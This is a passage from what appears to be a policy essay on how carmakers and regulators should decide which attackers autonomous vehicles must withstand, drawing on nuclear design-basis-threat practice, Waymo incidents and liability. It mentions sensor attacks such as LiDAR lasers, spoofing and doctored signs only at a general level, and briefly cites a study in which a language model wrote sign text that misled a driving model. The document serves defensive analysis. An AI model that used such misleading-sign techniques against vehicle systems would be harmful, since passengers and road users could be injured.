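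The United States also voted for the global rules, but they don't automatically bind American carmakers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that each country must put them into effect through its own regulatory process. NHTSA (2026) had asked for public comments on the draft, including how it might relate to future American rules. The agency's cybersecurity guidance, updated in 2022, is voluntary but more explicit about physical attacks than Regulation 155. It recommends that manufacturers consider altered road signs, GPS spoofing, blinded cameras, and jammed or spoofed LiDAR and radar.

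## Which attackers a vehicle should be built to withstand

Neither UN Regulation 155 nor the American guidance specifies how strong an attacker a car must withstand, so each company has to set its own standard. If the standard is too low, a casual attacker may be able to cause a crash, and if it is too high, the company spends money on stopping attackers who could throw a brick instead. The company could use at least four rules to set the standard, each of which gives bad results in some cases.

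### Four rules for drawing the line

Planning for the worst conceivable attacker is a useful exercise early in the design. If engineers assume that an attacker controls everything the cameras record at a junction, they have to ask what else would keep the car from driving into a lorry, and the answer may be a cheap check that also helps when a camera breaks. But it doesn't work as a standard for the finished car, because no car could meet it. A company that tried would never have a reason to stop spending, since it could always imagine a stronger attacker. Schneier (2015), in *Mickens on Security*, quotes a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", and that a good password and some care with email will probably do against anyone who isn't Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. The joke is a fair criticism of worst-case thinking, but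 it leaves out criminal groups that can hire an engineer, and they may be the attackers a carmaker can do most about.

Another rule is to make each attack as hard as the easiest other way to do the same harm, but no harder. It suits an ordinary car with an ordinary passenger, and follows from Gilmer and colleagues' point about knocking down the stop sign. Its weakness is that different parties control how hard each attack is. If fooling the software and removing the sign are about equally hard, neither the carmaker nor the city gains anything by improving its own part alone, so each has an excuse to wait for the other. The rule also treats two crashes as the same harm even if one looks like murder and the other like a software fault.

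A company could instead give priority to attacks that work across a fleet or leave no trace, since an attacker can't easily get the same result by throwing a brick. Attackers who work at scale are also easier to deter, because they need good odds. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a paper on internet crime, argues that mass attacks have to be profitable on average, and that many possible attacks never happen because they wouldn't be. Suppose each attempt on a robotaxi costs a gang $200 and brings in $1,000 when it works. At a 30 percent success rate, the gang makes an average of $100 per attempt. If the company halves that rate, the gang loses an average of $50 per attempt and has no reason to continue. Someone who wants to hurt one particular passenger would only need twice as many attempts on average.

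If Waymo had followed only this rule, though, it would have worked on laser attacks that nobody has confirmed on a road while people were smashing its cars' windows. The rule is also hard to apply to attacks that leave no trace, because no record shows how common they are.

The remaining rule is that a vehicle should be as secure as a careful human driver in the same place. Most people would understand this standard, and applying it reveals failures that the other rules miss. When a man attacked a Waymo with three passengers inside in January, a taxi driver "would have simply driven away", according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express. Marchiori and colleagues compare human and automated drivers on how easy they are to attack, how quickly they respond and recover, and how well they adapt. They expect highly automated cars to recover faster and to learn from attacks,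 but they base this on argument rather than measurement, and Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes is a reason to doubt that the cars will learn.

Comparing a vehicle with a human driver doesn't help decide whether it should withstand a laser aimed at its LiDAR. The comparison can also set the standard too low for a fleet, because a trick that fools one careful driver won't necessarily fool the next thousand, but it may fool every vehicle in the fleet. Passengers may also care about risks other than attacks. The Indian Express also describes two men who harassed a woman by standing in front of her Waymo. She felt like "a sitting duck", but still considered it safer than ride-hailing, where some of her drivers had watched videos at the wheel.

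A company could combine these rules. It could make every vehicle at least as resistant to attack as one with a human driver, stop spending on an ordinary car once attacking it is no easier than causing the same harm another way, and add more protection against attacks that would spread to other vehicles or stay hidden.

### How nuclear plants divide the job with the state

Nuclear plant owners have had a similar problem for decades, since a private company can't be expected to repel an army. The usual solution is a design basis threat, a written description of the adversary that the plant's own security has to defeat. The state takes primary responsibility for stronger adversaries.

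The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, explains how a state should write one. Officials collect intelligence on possible attackers and set aside those who lack the ability or the intention to cause serious harm. They shouldn't set aside attackers just because the plant's current defences would stop them, since the owner might later remove those defences. They then sort the remaining attackers into types and give each type a believable set of abilities, instead of combining the worst features of all of them. They may assume greater abilities if the intelligence is poor, or lesser ones if the defence would cost too much for the benefit. Finally, they adapt the description to a particular site or transport route. The description includes the number of attackers, their weapons, their funding, whether they have inside help and whether they are willing to die.

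This avoids the main problem with planning for the worst conceivable attacker because it gives the owner a definite opponent to design against. Mock attackers can then test whether the design works.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides which attacks a nuclear plant's owner must guard against. Under NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), plants don't have to be designed to withstand attacks by a foreign government or other enemy of the country. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the officials behind that rule were thinking of a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

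GAO also examined how the NRC revised its design basis threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It called the process generally logical, but found that staff had dropped certain weapons from the draft after the industry objected to them, a change the NRC attributed to further analysis. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the staff thought attackers could plausibly use, without stating any criteria for what a private security force could reasonably face. A regulator deciding which lasers a robotaxi should withstand would come under similar pressure, because the companies that pay for the defence also know most about its cost.

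NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal from June, would keep the design basis threat but drop the minimum of ten armed responders per nuclear plant. Plants could rely partly on the police or, with the commission's approval, entirely on them. Edwin Lyman, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), objects that local police may arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists. The NRC will also stop leading mock attacks by 2028 and instead watch plants run their own, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

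### Whether the split suits vehicles

Cars are much harder to protect in this way because there are so many of them. The American nuclear industry told GAO that it had spent over $1.2 billion on extra security since September 2001. That is about $18 million for each of 65 sites. The same sum spread over Waymo's 4,488 driverless vehicles would be about $267,000 per car, which is probably more than the car costs.

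Because cars move, the state also has less chance to stop an attack in progress than it does at a plant, where fences and guards can delay attackers until help arrives. A laser attack on a car travelling at 60 km/h is over in seconds, and even the six-minute attack in January had ended by the time the police arrived. The state therefore has to help mostly before an attack, by gathering intelligence and maintaining roads, or afterwards, by investigating.

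A nuclear plant can search its visitors and keep other people out, but anyone can stand beside the roads a vehicle uses. A plant can also keep its design basis threat secret, as the IAEA recommends. A carmaker can keep its own design basis threat secret too, but an attacker can still buy the car and find out what it withstands.

The IAEA's representative threat statement is simpler than a full design basis threat and would suit most vehicles better. It describes the attackers that a category of lower-risk facilities or materials might face, and the regulator turns it into fixed requirements. For robotaxis, the statement might describe two people on foot, with no inside help, who have ten minutes to attack using hand tools, bright lights and any published sticker design. During that time, the car would have to avoid hitting anyone and keep its passengers safe, but it would be allowed to stop.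 A testing laboratory could check whether a car met these requirements, and a company would know when it had done enough. The state could reserve full design basis threats for the few vehicles that could do exceptional harm.

### How the cut-off differs between vehicles

*Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) distinguishes between threat models that start from the attacker and those that start from the asset. The table shows why it would be a mistake for a carmaker to protect every copy of the same car equally, as it might if it considered only the asset.

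| Vehicle | Attackers to plan for | Attackers to leave mainly to others |
|---|---|---|
| Private car | People with everyday objects or a copied design | An expert pursuing this one driver |
| Robotaxi fleet | A small team with an expert and time to practise, if the attack could spread | A hostile state |
| Driverless lorry, valuable cargo | A gang that can spend part of the cargo's value | A gang prepared to use heavy weapons |
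| Driverless lorry, dangerous cargo | An organised group with inside help | A foreign military |
| Car carrying a likely assassination target | A state's agents, with a protection team as well as the car | An open military attack |

Private car owners mostly have to worry about vandals, thieves and perhaps a personal enemy. An enemy can wait outside the owner's house instead of attacking the car, so better sensors would give little protection. Matching a careful human driver is a reasonable standard for private cars.

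A fleet needs a higher standard of security than a private car, even if the cars are identical. Suppose a doctored sign causes a crash once in every 10,000 times a car passes it. An owner who passes it twice a day would expect a crash about once in 14 years. A company whose fleet passes it 500 times a day would expect one every 20 days. The manufacturer of a popular private car also has to plan for a stronger attacker than any single owner would, because many of its cars will pass the sign.

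Thieves who want a lorry's cargo need to stop the lorry somewhere quiet, which they could do with a few cones. A gang that expected to make $100,000 from a load could easily afford the LiDAR equipment used in the 60 km/h tests, which cost about $13,700 including laboratory instruments, but wouldn't need it. Better sensors would therefore barely affect the gang's plans. The operator would get more from strong locks, a hidden tracker, a route with few isolated stretches and staff who call the police when the lorry stops unexpectedly. Removing the driver helps in one way, because it leaves nobody in the cab to threaten or bribe, although the gang can still bribe someone in the control room.

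A lorry carrying dangerous cargo could harm people who live along the route and never chose the risk. There are also far fewer of these lorries than cars, so a full design basis threat is more practical. Nuclear shipments offer a model. The IAEA's method allows for particular routes, and NTI's *Operator and Government Efforts to Preserve Nuclear Security* counts shippers as well as plant operators among the first line of defence. For a tanker of toxic chemicals, the cheapest precautions might be a crewed escort vehicle and a ban on driving through city centres. If an escort costs more than a driver, that is a good reason not to make the lorry driverless.

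The average passenger's risk is irrelevant to someone a state wants to kill, and a crash that looks accidental may be worth millions to the attacker. No mass-market car can withstand that threat, and it would be wasteful to build every robotaxi to try. A protection team can vary the route, check the road ahead and use an armoured car whose driver is willing to ram a roadblock. Booking a robotaxi in someone else's name keeps the attacker from knowing in advance which car will come. But once the attacker finds the car, one person can keep it from moving by standing in front of it, so a protection team would have good reason to avoid robotaxis.

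### Who pays for the attacks that get through

Some attacks will succeed no matter which attackers a company builds its vehicles to withstand, and the operator usually pays first, through repairs, lost fares and claims. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* quotes a city spokesperson who holds Waymo responsible for the safe operation of its cars, and reports that the company would be liable if one of them caused a crash. That leaves open whether Waymo could recover the money from an attacker, whom the police might never find.

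Sometimes the consequences of an attack could fall on another driver. Westword describes a crash in August 2026 in which a driver hit the car in front and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Both drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. Waymo said it had stopped for a pedestrian, and the police cited the rear driver for following too closely. Nothing suggests this was an attack. But if someone had made the Waymo brake for a pedestrian who wasn't there, the police might well have cited the same driver without anyone noticing the attack.

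Passengers risk injury, which compensation can't undo. One passenger in the January attack stopped using Waymo at night, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). That is a minor inconvenience if he has another way home. The company could help more by giving passengers a button that sounds the horn and calls the police, which would be far cheaper than another LiDAR.

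Operators can also sue attackers, as Waymo did twice in 2024 (The San Francisco Standard, *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?*, 2024). In one suit it accused a woman of slashing tyres on 19 cars and causing nearly $22,000 in damage. In the other it accused a man of deliberately hitting a Waymo with his Tesla, which the company said cost it $46,000. A lawsuit works only if the company can identify the attacker, and recovers money only if the attacker can pay. It may still be better value than hardware. Stopping the man behind the Denver egg attacks would protect every Waymo in the city from him, which no sensor could do. Because prosecutors treated those attacks as a civil matter, Waymo had to do much of the work of stopping him.

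An insurer can spread the cost of scattered attacks over many customers, and can charge less for cars kept overnight in a guarded depot. An attack that works on a whole fleet is harder to insure against, because the claims arrive together. The manufacturer is best placed to deal with that risk, because it can correct the software in every car. It can also store enough raw sensor data to show whether a crash was an attack. Cities can fasten signs securely and replace missing ones quickly, which protects human drivers as well. National governments can track down illegal jammers, and only they can threaten another state with consequences for an attack.

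It makes sense to assign each remaining risk to whoever can reduce it most cheaply, as long as they know they bear it and can cope with it. Lyman's objection to relying on the police applies here too. A robotaxi company that tells passengers to lock the doors and wait should know how long the police take to arrive and whether the windows can withstand an attack for that long.

### Why a cut-off expires

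A threat model that was reasonable when a car went on sale may be too weak a few years later. The NRC added vehicle bombs to its design basis threat after two incidents in 1993, and assumed more attackers after September 2001. In both cases, it revised the model only after someone had shown what was possible. In June 2026, its chairman said that its security rules had for too long reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026).

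For cars, one reason is that equipment improves and gets cheaper. LiDAR fingerprinting, for instance, held off removal attacks for only about two years.

Another reason is that attackers can buy the car and study it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the order of moves matters, because if the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train the software to resist them. A carmaker usually has to go first, because it sells a finished car and attackers then have years to practise on it. The company can update the software later, but an update can't replace a LiDAR that fires in a predictable pattern. Robotaxis are harder to obtain, though that may change as companies retire old ones and their parts reach the second-hand market.

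AI could also reduce the expertise that an attack requires, though there is still little direct evidence of this for vehicles. Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could draw graphs that trace an attack through a car's software, a task human experts had done by hand, and saw potential for automating it. In the *CHAI* study, a language model suggested the wording of signs that misled another model about whether to drive on. Both results concern planning an attack, and neither shows AI helping someone build a laser system or keep it aimed at a moving car.

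An economic argument about computer intrusion offers only indirect evidence about physical attacks. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, summarises a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues that defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. If AI makes development cheap, targets with few victims become worth attacking. An attack that earns $500 per victim needs 100 victims to break even if it costs $50,000 to develop, but only ten if it costs $5,000. Physical attackers would benefit less, because somebody still has to go to the road each time and risk getting caught.

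Under the attack-potential method, even a limited reduction in the expertise an attack requires could raise its feasibility rating without any change to the car. The illustrative LiDAR attack scored 23 points, eight of them because it needed several kinds of expert. If AI let one proficient person do the same work, expertise would score three points and the total would fall to 18. That would raise the attack's feasibility from low to medium.

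The IAEA suggests reviewing threat statements every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if an event changes the threat. A carmaker could do the same, and treat a newly published attack on one of its sensors as such an event. The IAEA also recommends agreeing in advance on extra measures for periods of higher threat. A robotaxi company might slow its cars, add remote staff and avoid certain streets during a riot or after a credible warning, then return to normal.

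Hardware needs more foresight. The IAEA notes that designing a new plant to withstand a stronger adversary than today's may cost less than upgrading it later. For a car, that might mean mounting the sensors so that a mechanic can replace them, and including enough spare computing power to run checks developed later.
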